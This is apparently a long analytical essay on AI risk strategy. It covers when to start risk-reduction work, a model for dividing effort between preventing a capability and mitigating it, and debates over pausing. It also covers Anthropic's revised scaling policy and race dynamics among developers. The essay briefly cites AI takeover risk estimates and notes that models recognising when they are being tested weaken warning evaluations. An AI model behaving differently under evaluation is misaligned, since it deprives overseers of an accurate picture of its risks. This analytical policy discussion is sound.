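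Early and late versions of a danger may have different causes. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an EA Forum reference entry, gives the example of climate change. Large impacts within the next decade would probably come from unforeseen feedback effects, whereas later ones could come from the steady build-up of warming. Likewise, a dangerous AI built in 2027 would probably resemble today's models, which researchers can work on directly, whereas more general knowledge is more likely to be useful against one built in 2045.

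### Whether early work is wasted

Critics of early work fear that the money will achieve nothing, either because the capability never arrives or because it takes an unexpected form. In the worked example, a three-year project begun now goes unused in 40% of cases. The capability never arrives in only a quarter of those, and in the rest the project finishes too late. Waiting five years raises the chance of an unused project to 57%.

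Waiting saves some money, because in about 37% of cases the capability arrives during the five years and the funder can cancel the project. Starting now adds 17 percentage points to the chance of being ready and 37 points to the chance of having to pay. It is therefore the better choice if having the project ready in time is worth more than about 2.2 times its cost (37 ÷ 17). Most work against a catastrophe should easily exceed that threshold if it has a fair chance of succeeding, but a speculative project might not.

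As forecasts have shortened, more people have raised the opposite objection, that slow work is already too late. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have any real influence. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He sees a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance of early AI. These estimates depend heavily on his forecast. If the chance of arrival within five years were 80%, the book would keep only 20% of its value.

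Even well-chosen early work can look foolish afterwards. Cotton-Barratt noted that if people prepare for an early arrival that has a 1% chance of happening, in most of the other 99 cases the danger will seem in hindsight to have been close to zero. He thought the fear of looking silly probably keeps people away from such work, and that it is hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years on something that will very likely seem a waste of time.

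## Dividing effort between prevention, delay and mitigation

Money for a treaty campaign is money that doesn't go to alignment research or hospital generators, so people who have decided to start now still have to choose what to start. A small model shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance that somebody builds the capability, D the harm it would do with no mitigation, and m the share of that harm that mitigation removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The expected loss is

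p(1 − m)D.

If p is 0.8, m is 0.25 and the unmitigated harm is 1,000 deaths, the expected loss is 600 deaths.

Lowering p saves (1 − m)D per unit, since a capability that nobody builds would have done only the harm that mitigation failed to remove. Raising m saves pD per unit, since mitigation helps only if somebody builds the capability. Suppose a given amount of effort can either lower p or raise m by the same small amount. Mitigation is then the better buy when p is greater than 1 − m, or

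p + m > 1.

A high p is therefore not enough to give mitigation priority. With p at 0.9, mitigation takes priority only if existing measures already remove more than a tenth of the harm. If they remove less, prevention is the better use of effort, even though it will probably fail. The rule also implies that the better mitigation already works, the stronger the case for more of it. This looks odd, but it follows because good mitigation makes it matter less whether anybody builds the capability, which weakens the case for prevention.

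### Three cases

The inputs in this table are inventions to show the method, and nobody should quote them as estimates.

| Capability | p | m | Expected loss | Lowering p by 0.05 saves | Raising m by 0.05 saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack that AI can already carry out | 1 | Any | (1 − m)D | Nothing, because p can't fall | 0.05D |
| Likely misuse capability | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63D | 0.035D | 0.045D |
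| Superintelligence | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.54D | 0.045D | 0.03D |

Small changes to p or m can reverse the result in the last row. If a reader keeps p at 0.6 but thinks current methods would remove half the harm from superintelligence, p + m is 1.1. Mitigation still saves 0.03D, but prevention saves only 0.025D. If the reader instead keeps m at 0.1 and raises p to 0.95, mitigation is slightly better, saving 0.0475D compared with 0.045D for prevention.

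The table compares prevention with mitigation for each capability, but it can't rank the capabilities because D differs between them. If superintelligence could do 100 times as much harm as the cyber capability, the worse option in its row would avert 60 times as much harm as the better option in the cyber row. The choice of which danger to work on can therefore matter far more than how to divide the effort spent on it.

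In the model, a larger budget reduces the expected loss most when it all goes to one kind of work, because each kind lowers the value of the other. In the superintelligence case, six steps of 0.05 on prevention cut the expected loss from 0.54D to 0.27D, while six on mitigation cut it to 0.36D and three on each cut it to about 0.34D. In practice, most large budgets should still be split, because the first million spent on a problem tends to achieve more than the tenth, and because nobody knows the model's inputs.

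### What delay is worth

Delay reduces the loss by giving people time to raise m. If they raise it by 0.1 a year, a six-month delay makes m 0.05 higher when the capability arrives. With p at 0.9, that saves 0.045D, the same as the mitigation step in the misuse row. If nobody does safety work during the six months, the delay only postpones the harm. At the same rate of progress, the two-month delay that Lifland expects from a 60 to 90 day waiting period would save about 0.015D.

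Delay can also allow time for work other than alignment research. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* (2026) points out that a slower pace would give people time to retrain, legislators time to protect incomes, and organisations time to repair their systems before AI-driven hacking breaks them. Its writer accepts that these benefits have to be weighed against the drawbacks of delaying AI.

Progress on m is unlikely to be steady, so the timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Amodei in effect objected to the 2023 proposals for a pause on the grounds that m would have risen slowly. Suppose m rises by 0.02 a year with weak models and 0.2 a year with strong ones. A six-month delay is then worth 0.009D early on and 0.09D later. Waiting until a delay is more valuable is risky, though, because governments may lose the ability to impose one in the meantime.

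Some delays could even lower m. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns of an "overhang", in which progress accumulates during restraint and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it. The essay also notes that a strict halt could block the alignment research it is meant to make time for. A well-designed delay therefore has to let some AI research continue, which makes the delay harder to enforce.

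### Counting the benefits

So far the model has treated the capability as nothing but a danger. Let B be the benefit that people would get from it. Keeping it unbuilt now costs B, so each unit of reduction in p is worth only

(1 − m)D − B.

In the superintelligence row, prevention saves less than mitigation once B exceeds 0.3D, and it saves nothing once B reaches 0.9D. If B were 0.4D, for example, cutting p by 0.05 would save 0.025D, compared with 0.03D for mitigation.

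The only downside of delay is that people miss the benefits while they wait. If m rises by 0.1 a year, a year's delay is worthwhile as long as a year of benefits is worth less than 0.1D. The chance p does not affect this comparison, because both the gain and the loss arise only if somebody eventually builds the capability. People who completely disagree about whether the capability is inevitable can therefore still agree about delay.

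They are more likely to disagree about B and D. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, which would make even a short delay harmful. Dickens replies in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a report the research group Rethink Priorities commissioned in 2025, that the risk of extinction easily outweighs the harm of waiting a few decades. He admits that this depends on valuing future generations roughly as much as people alive today, and on a meaningful risk of extinction. A reader who rejects either assumption would estimate a much smaller D.

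Dickens also considers whether AI would protect people from other threats to their survival, which would be part of B. He answers that specialists in these risks mostly put the danger from AI at 10 to 100 times that from everything else combined. Those figures are opinions about events that have never happened, and Dickens puts little weight on any single forecast. Still, someone who shares the specialists' worry about AI can't easily use the other threats as a reason to hurry.

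### What the model leaves out

The break-even rule assumes that a unit of effort changes p and m by the same amount. If it instead lowers p by a and raises m by b, mitigation is better when bp is greater than a(1 − m). In the misuse row, prevention becomes better once effort lowers p about 1.3 times as fast as it raises m. Nobody can measure either rate that precisely, so reasonable people will often disagree about cases close to break-even.

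Dickens thinks neither policy nor technical research is likely to prevent extinction, but he is more hopeful about policy. He argues that researchers know enough about alignment to see that they are nowhere near solving it, whereas AI regulation is popular with the public. He also cites SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that passed the legislature and failed only because the governor vetoed it. This is decent evidence that one state can pass a safety law, but much weaker evidence that a global ban is achievable, because a ban would require more of companies and rival governments would have to agree to it.

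Effort also goes further where few people are working. The summary of Dickens's report estimates that turning safety research into law and practice receives less than a tenth of the funding that the research does. Using LinkedIn data, Jason Green-Lowe counted about three AI governance researchers for every advocate. Dickens suggests that the value of extra money may be inversely proportional to what others have spent. If so, a tenfold gap in funding matters far more than the differences between columns in the table, where the largest ratio for an unbuilt capability is 1.5.

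However, some advocacy is mitigation and some research is prevention. For example, a lobbyist might want companies to test their models, and an engineer might design chip monitoring for a treaty. Safety research may also be neglected compared with research on making AI more capable, which gets about 100 times as much investment as alignment, according to *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (Dickens, 2026).

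Climate policy is the most obvious source of a benchmark. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. (Climate specialists use "mitigation" to mean cutting emissions, which is closer to what this report calls prevention.) The figure is what governments and companies spend, and nobody has shown that it is the right share even for the climate. Climate damage also tends to grow with each extra tonne of emissions, whereas a single AI system might do most of the harm.

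#### Thresholds

In the model, raising m from 0.1 to 0.15 is worth as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.85. Anyone who accepts that developers get no second try with superintelligence will doubt this, because they will expect m to stay near zero until alignment methods are good enough and then jump. On this view, a small improvement in the methods helps only if it makes them good enough. Prevention can have a threshold too, because a treaty may barely lower p if even one capable country disobeys it.

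*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises plans that work only if several conditions all hold. If a plan needs five independent conditions and each has an 80% chance of being true, the plan has only a 33% chance of working. The post recommends combining actions that depend on different conditions, so that the combination can still work if one or two of them fail. This is a good reason to fund both prevention and mitigation, and it counts against specialising, which the model supports. A funder with a small budget may still have to specialise, because dividing the money among five projects could leave each below its threshold.

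#### Work that serves both ends

Some work lowers p and raises m at once. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* lists "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given kind of AI is, alongside safety progress as a factor that makes advanced AI safer. Engineers can use good evaluations to decide which flaws to fix, and governments can use them to decide when to stop a project. Reports of serious incidents are useful in much the same way, and Lifland supports Amodei's proposal to make companies publish them. Barnett notes that chip monitoring can also serve both purposes, because it would help governments enforce either a halt or a rule that developers use certain safety techniques in training.

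Such work can be worth choosing even if it is less effective at each task. In the misuse row, a project that lowers p by 0.03 and raises m by 0.03 saves about 0.047D, slightly more than a project that raises m by 0.05 and does nothing else.

The advantage disappears if the evaluations are poor. Zvi wants independent audits of companies' risk reports but doesn't see how a law could keep an uncooperative company from easily gaming its report. He adds that companies that promised outside evaluators the same access as employees have given them less, partly to protect trade secrets. A funder should check whether evaluators can see what they need and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

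#### The option to stop

The model uses one average value for m, which leaves out the benefit of being able to change course. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with m at 0.9, or impossible in the time available, with m at 0. If nobody can stop development, p is 1 and the expected loss is 0.55D. The average m is 0.45, so mitigation is the better choice under the rule.

Suppose that governments will learn which case they are in before anyone builds the system, and that they can stop the project if it is the bad one. The expected loss then falls by 0.5D, to 0.05D, or by only 0.25D if stopping would work half the time. The ability to stop is worth having even for someone who expects never to use it, which is why Barnett urges governments to preserve it. But the example assumes that a clear warning arrives in time, and models that recognise when people are testing them make that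 less likely.

### The dispute over pausing and safety research

Published arguments about how to divide effort often look like disagreements about values. Most of them are disagreements about particular inputs to the model.

One disagreement is about how fast m can rise before a pause. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI predicts that meaningful technical safety work will come only after governments have paused AI development and gained real power over companies. If that is right, safety research done now has almost no effect on m, and all effort should go to winning the pause. Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint, but in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* he argues that safety research is very much worth doing even if alignment is hard, especially research on making AI systems that can safely do alignment work themselves.

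Carlsmith's argument is stronger than PauseAI's, because a pause is valuable mainly for the research people do during it, and a research field takes time to build. If campaigners won a pause next year and nobody had worked on alignment in the meantime, people would spend part of it recruiting and training researchers. PauseAI's position would be much stronger if most current safety work mainly helped companies sell better products, as some of it has.

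Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long a slowdown has to last, which in the model's terms is a disagreement about how high m can get within a year or two. A funder who can't decide between them could pay for work that would show who is right, such as tests of whether alignment methods keep working as models get stronger.

Political will is another disputed input. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out plans for different amounts of it:

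- Plan A needs strong international cooperation and gives researchers about ten years.
- Plan B has the US government secure one to three years.
- Plan C uses a leading company's own lead of two to nine months.
- Plan D leaves a small team inside a company to do what it can with limited computing power.

He adds a Plan E for even less political will. His estimates of AI takeover risk range from 7% with the most will to 75% with the least. He would still put most effort into Plans C and D, which require far less political support.

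His figures could also support the opposite priority, since moving from the worst situation to the best would cut the risk by 68 percentage points. They don't show how far an extra unit of effort would move governments. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) argues that advocacy now achieves more than research per unit of effort, and that people should judge AI governance work by the minds it changes. The post cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities. The survey shows what these leaders think the field needs, but it doesn't measure how much advocacy accomplishes.

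Dickens adds that specialists would ideally spend 10 to 20 years studying how to govern AI and then campaign for whatever they agreed on, but transformative AI may well arrive first. He answers the worry that advocacy will backfire with his own review of protests, which found that peaceful ones increased public support. He concedes that he has no direct evidence about other kinds of advocacy, and that some past campaigns backfired because stressing AI's importance encouraged people to build it.

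*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* (2024) questions whether the two compete for one budget. Regulation uses political attention and alignment research uses money, so a government can often do more of both. According to the post, the answer to its title question depends on how hard alignment is, and the best-informed people disagree wildly about that. It recommends putting money and effort into examining the experts' reasoning. The point about separate budgets holds for a government, but less so for a campaigner who has one meeting with a minister and must decide which request to make first.

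Several people in this dispute recommend the kind of work they do. The PauseAI organiser campaigns for a pause, Carlsmith works at Anthropic (though he writes only for himself), and the post about political will contains a conflict-of-interest disclosure. People naturally choose jobs they believe in, so this doesn't show that any of them is wrong, but it is a reason to ask each of them for evidence about the disputed input instead of counting how many favour each side.

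### What each actor can change

A laboratory has much control over m for its own models and little over p for the world. If it is ahead, it can do what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", which means slowing down to spend more time on safety without falling behind. A six-month lead is worth using this way only if staff and computers move to safety work. The laboratory should also publish the methods it develops, because the world gains little if a careful laboratory's model is safe and a rival releases a dangerous one a month later. A laboratory that concludes it can't proceed safely can drop out of the race and put its resources into safety research for everyone. To lower p, a laboratory has to support laws that bind its competitors too.

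A government can regulate every company in its territory and pay for protection that no company would sell. For hacking, where p is already 1, it should spend its money on repair and recovery. For superintelligence, it should first secure the ability to stop development. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, but more hopeful about it than about restraint between countries. He would ban development that might kill everyone until a neutral party had certified that the developer met clear safety standards. The developer's safety case would have to be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

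Rival governments are the harder problem, but *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives a reason to doubt that they are bound to race. In its example, the risk of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose a government values a future that it leads at 100, one that its rival leads at 40, a shared one at 70 and extinction at 0. If the rival rushes, rushing has an expected value of 50 and holding back has one of 16, so the government rushes. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 50, but holding back is worth 63. Each side then wants to do what the other does, so inspections and credible promises can change the outcome. The reasoning fails if either government doesn't believe in the danger, because that government will rush whatever the other does.

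Funders can't pass laws or slow a training run, but they can pay for work that companies and governments neglect. A new grant matters for what it adds to the work others already fund. A large foundation will run into diminishing returns, so it should support both prevention and mitigation, along with independent evaluation, which helps with each. A small donor can reasonably give everything to the most neglected good project. For both kinds of funder, a grant for delay makes sense only if someone is also paying for the work that the delay makes possible.

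For researchers, skill can outweigh the difference between the columns. In the superintelligence row, prevention is worth 1.5 times as much as mitigation for equal progress, so someone equally suited to both should lean towards prevention, but someone who would be twice as productive in alignment research as in advocacy should stay in research. In the misuse row, mitigation is worth more, but a specialist in arms control should still work on prevention if they would be at least about 1.3 times as effective at it.

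## How the claim that it will be built anyway is misused

A laboratory that can do little to stop its rivals may decide that, since someone will build the dangerous system anyway, it should build it first. Two of the leading AI companies were founded partly because of some form of this argument.

### From a forecast to a company

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would earn what a start-up might pay them. Altman, Musk and several others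 founded OpenAI that December.

Altman's forecast may well have been right, but it was about humanity as a whole and had no deadline. It gave no reason to think Google would succeed soon, or that a new laboratory would handle the technology better. A month later, Altman and Musk discussed an open letter calling for regulation. In Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman proposes to delay the letter until the laboratory is under way, and Musk agrees. Altman evidently wanted some constraints on AI. But starting the laboratory first was not a neutral choice, because a company with staff and investors has more to lose from strict rules than two people with a plan.

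Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, makes a more cautious version of the claim. Amodei thinks that if companies like his refused to build AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian states would build it instead, but he considers it reckless to hurry. Anthropic's answer is to work at the frontier and make companies compete on safety, the "race to the top". For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

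### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023, initially limited this strategy. It specified the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

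Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said responsible developers would then lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

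According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards by default, which it could weaken if competitors lacked similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. It still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. But it now recommends that the whole industry protect model weights from theft by governments, and no longer promises to do so alone. In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models.

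The new policy makes a narrower claim than Altman's email. Someone can believe that stopping alone would do no good without believing that anyone should try to finish first.

### The best case for joining

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends working at the frontier in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His wife is Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. He thinks many of the people building AI either don't believe in the risks or are willing to run them. He says they would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. He expects progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies.

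Meanwhile, he argues, a frontier company can invent cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out practices that governments could later require, and gather evidence about what advanced AI can do. Some companies have copied others. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed, and note that such frameworks became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

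In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky also credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Because the goal was public, busy teams cooperated on work they might otherwise have neglected. However, Karnofsky developed the idea of such policies with METR, which evaluates models but doesn't compete to build them, so METR deserves some of the credit.

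### What the argument needs

Joining the race to build a dangerous system lowers the risk only if a rival would build it anyway, the newcomer doesn't speed up the race too much, and the result is safer if the newcomer wins.

The argument "better us than them" can fail even when a careful laboratory would build a safer system than its rival, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reckless rival has a 90% chance of building a system if nobody competes with it, and its system would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the careful laboratory stays out, the risk is 18%. The laboratory's own system would carry a 10% risk, but competition leaves everyone less time for safety work, which adds 5 percentage points whoever wins. If the laboratory joins and is certain to win, the risk is 15%, so joining helps. If it has only an even chance of winning, the risk is 20%, so it should stay out.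 It should also stay out, even if it is certain to win, when the rival has only a 70% chance of building the system alone, because the risk without the laboratory is then 14%.

The effect on speed is probably the argument's weakest point. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so OpenAI seems to have hurried the company Altman wanted to beat. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* argues that safety-minded researchers had already helped accelerate the field from inside OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Kaplan and Christiano belonged to the same small group. Karnofsky concedes that people who work on AI capabilities for the sake of safety speed up progress, and that he would prefer it slower, all else being equal. He still thinks their leaving would do more harm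 than good.

Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Zvi takes this as a reason not to race for the lead, since Anthropic could improve its competitors' practices from second place. He adds that Anthropic's progress encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

People who use the argument in good faith should be able to name the rival, say what evidence would show it had stopped, and support rules that would bind both sides. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less for regulation than its own reasoning suggested it should. Amodei has since proposed a law, which answers part of that criticism.

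### The Manhattan Project after the rival dropped out

Altman's comparison with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a good test of these conditions. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But in 1942 the German authorities decided not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had learned from captured documents how little the German scientists had achieved. The American work still continued, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

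The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Germany from using one. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he left by the end of the year. Accounts of the Manhattan Project usually describe him as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. He later recalled that scientific curiosity was the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers.

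Germany had therefore dropped out of the race years before the project finished. The project didn't speed up Germany's work, but it did help the Soviet Union. Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on its secrets, and after Hiroshima Stalin made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. An American bomb was surely safer than a Nazi one, but that was no longer a reason to continue the work once no Nazi bomb was coming.

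Supporters could point to the war with Japan, or to the likelihood that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb eventually. Those may have been good reasons, but they were new ones and needed their own defence. There is reason for suspicion when a project keeps the same plan after its rival changes. An AI company would fit this pattern if it said it had to beat Google, then another American company, and now China, without ever reconsidering whether to race.

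Rotblat's departure also supports Karnofsky's view, since it had no visible effect on the schedule. One person can refuse for good reasons and still not change what gets built. Rotblat achieved more afterwards through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

### How a forecast can make itself true

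Two developers are each deciding whether to build a dangerous system. The table gives the value of each result to the developer making the choice.

| This developer's choice | If the other holds back | If the other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 | 1 |

Both do best if both hold back, but the worst result is to hold back alone. Let q be the probability that the other builds. Holding back is worth 4(1 − q) on average, and building is worth 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q. Holding back is therefore better only when

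4 − 4q > 3 − 2q, which means q < 1/2.

If each developer thinks the other has a 60% chance of building, holding back is worth 1.6 and building is worth 1.8. Both build, each gets 1, and each concludes that it was right about the other. If each had put the chance at 40%, holding back would have been worth 2.4 and building 2.2, so both would have held back and each gotten 4. Only the forecast differs between the two cases, so a widely believed forecast that somebody will build the system can be enough to produce the bad result.

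If building alone is worth 5 instead of 3, building is worth 5 − 4q. That is always 1 more than holding back, so building is the better choice whatever the other developer does. Game theorists call this version a prisoner's dilemma and the earlier one an assurance game or stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help because neither side's choice depends on what it expects from the other.

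A penalty for building can change both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than 1 makes holding back the better choice for both players. In the assurance game, a penalty of only 0.5 makes holding back the better choice as long as q is below three-quarters.

### Critics of inevitability talk

In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits objects to the claim that AI is inevitable, calling it the latest form of an old belief that nobody can stop an innovation once people start working on it. He points out that companies selling AI benefit when people see it as inevitable. He finds the national security case for investing in AI compelling, but warns that accepting it completely favours an arms race over arms control and leads Americans to overlook poorer countries, where the major powers might use AI weapons.

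His main example of a change of course is the smartphone. Americans came to see phones and social media as a fact of life, but school districts began to ban phones after evidence of harm to teenagers. This shows that people can reverse the way they use a technology, but not that they can leave one unbuilt, since phones remain on sale everywhere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also writes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, and his reason applies more directly to whether a technology gets built. He thinks new technologies follow the money and that regulation can change where the money is.

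Forecasters can fairly defend their motives by saying that naming a strong tendency isn't endorsing it, just as a doctor who predicts a bad flu season isn't in favour of flu, and that anyone who wants to stop a race has to understand what drives it. Unlike flu viruses, however, AI developers and governments respond to forecasts, so in the assurance game a forecast can make building more likely even if the forecaster hates the result. Saying nothing doesn't solve the problem, because a developer whose rival is already building needs to know.

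Forecasters can reduce the harm by giving a date and a condition, such as "likely within ten years unless the major governments restrict training". Calling a capability "inevitable" without either is a misuse to watch for, especially when the speaker gains if listeners stop resisting. Quartz quotes Amodei as saying in January 2026 that humanity is entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". He has a commercial interest, but he has since asked for laws to slow AI down, so he evidently doesn't think the pace is inevitable.

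### Which game AI developers are in

Even the people behind Anthropic's policy describe the situation differently from one another. Anthropic wrote that "a collective action problem" drove the change, which suggests that developers would all gain from restraint if they could arrange it. Karnofsky strongly denies that AI is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would rather everyone held back than everyone built. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier want to race and would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. Such a company has no reason to accept even a perfectly enforceable mutual promise unless it changes its mind about the danger or a law forces it to.

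The two descriptions are compatible if Anthropic means only that its own restraint can't keep the world safe. They still justify different spending. Someone who thinks developers are in an assurance game should pay for inspections and communication, which would lower each side's estimate of q. In a prisoner's dilemma, penalties matter more. If Karnofsky is right, the first step is to persuade the sceptics or pass laws over their objections.

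Events since Karnofsky's interview count slightly against him. He had expected rivals to celebrate a competitor's withdrawal, but Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal for slowing down. However, Amodei was asking everyone to slow down together, and responding favourably didn't commit Altman or Musk to anything. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, so its rivals had commercial reasons to like a slowdown.

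Karnofsky and Amodei agree more about the remedy than about the race itself. Karnofsky says that making AI very safe would require getting out of the race, with everyone following the same rules. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei thinks self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He wants the rules to be mandatory, as they are for aircraft and medicines.

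Karnofsky disagrees with Williams and Freund about whether one company could start this process by pausing. He describes a wide grey zone in which a company can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. He thinks a company that paused in that zone would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that could have pushed others to act. Neither view has been tested in practice, because the pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks.

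### Safety work as a licence to go faster

People who expect a capability to arrive anyway can also make the mistake of treating each improvement in mitigation as permission to speed up. Suppose a company halves the chance that a new model causes a disaster, from 1% to 0.5%, and feels safe enough to release 12 models a year instead of 4. The yearly risk rises from about 4% to about 6%, even though each model is safer. It is hard to prove that this has happened at a real company, since companies don't publish the schedules they would have followed without the safeguards.

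Karnofsky hopes that companies can get large safety benefits from measures that burden them very little, because competitors will copy such measures. That is sensible, but a company could adopt all of them and still lack a more burdensome one that it needs, such as protecting its model weights from governments' best hackers. He sees no plausible way to achieve that protection within about two years, except by pausing or by making security such a priority that the effect would be similar. If a company lacks it, having many other safeguards is little evidence that the company is safe.

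Safety rules can also affect the measurements they depend on. Under Anthropic's old policy, if the company found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to pause. Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he was glad to remove the pressure.

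A company's schedule is the best place to look for this mistake. If the release date never moves when safety work falls behind, or if the company cites its safeguards as a reason to release sooner, the safeguards are not controlling the pace. By this test, Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next model counts in its favour.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

People who want a capability left unbuilt are more prone to the opposite mistake, relying on a promise that nobody can enforce. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* writes that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus to the mast. Karnofsky replies in effect that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for the false impression.

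The policy had an escape clause from the start. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The next version widened this to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which could easily happen in a competitive industry. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause, and a commenter under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* had the same doubt.

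Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy led the company to build safeguards it might otherwise have neglected. Karnofsky attributes this to companies working hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public target. Some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but that goes too far. Still, the fear of embarrassment is weak compared with the fear of losing a lead worth billions of dollars, so a voluntary promise is least reliable when keeping it would cost the most. Even a treaty can fail this way if it has no inspectors, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

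Before relying on a company's promise, a funder should find out who would notice a violation, who could punish it, and whether the company can change the promise on its own. Anthropic, for example, unilaterally rewrote its pledge to pause. According to Diario TI, Amodei describes the company's newer voluntary measures, including the postponed training run, as experiments and not permanent commitments. These measures may well reduce risk while they last, but no one should assume they will still be in place next year.
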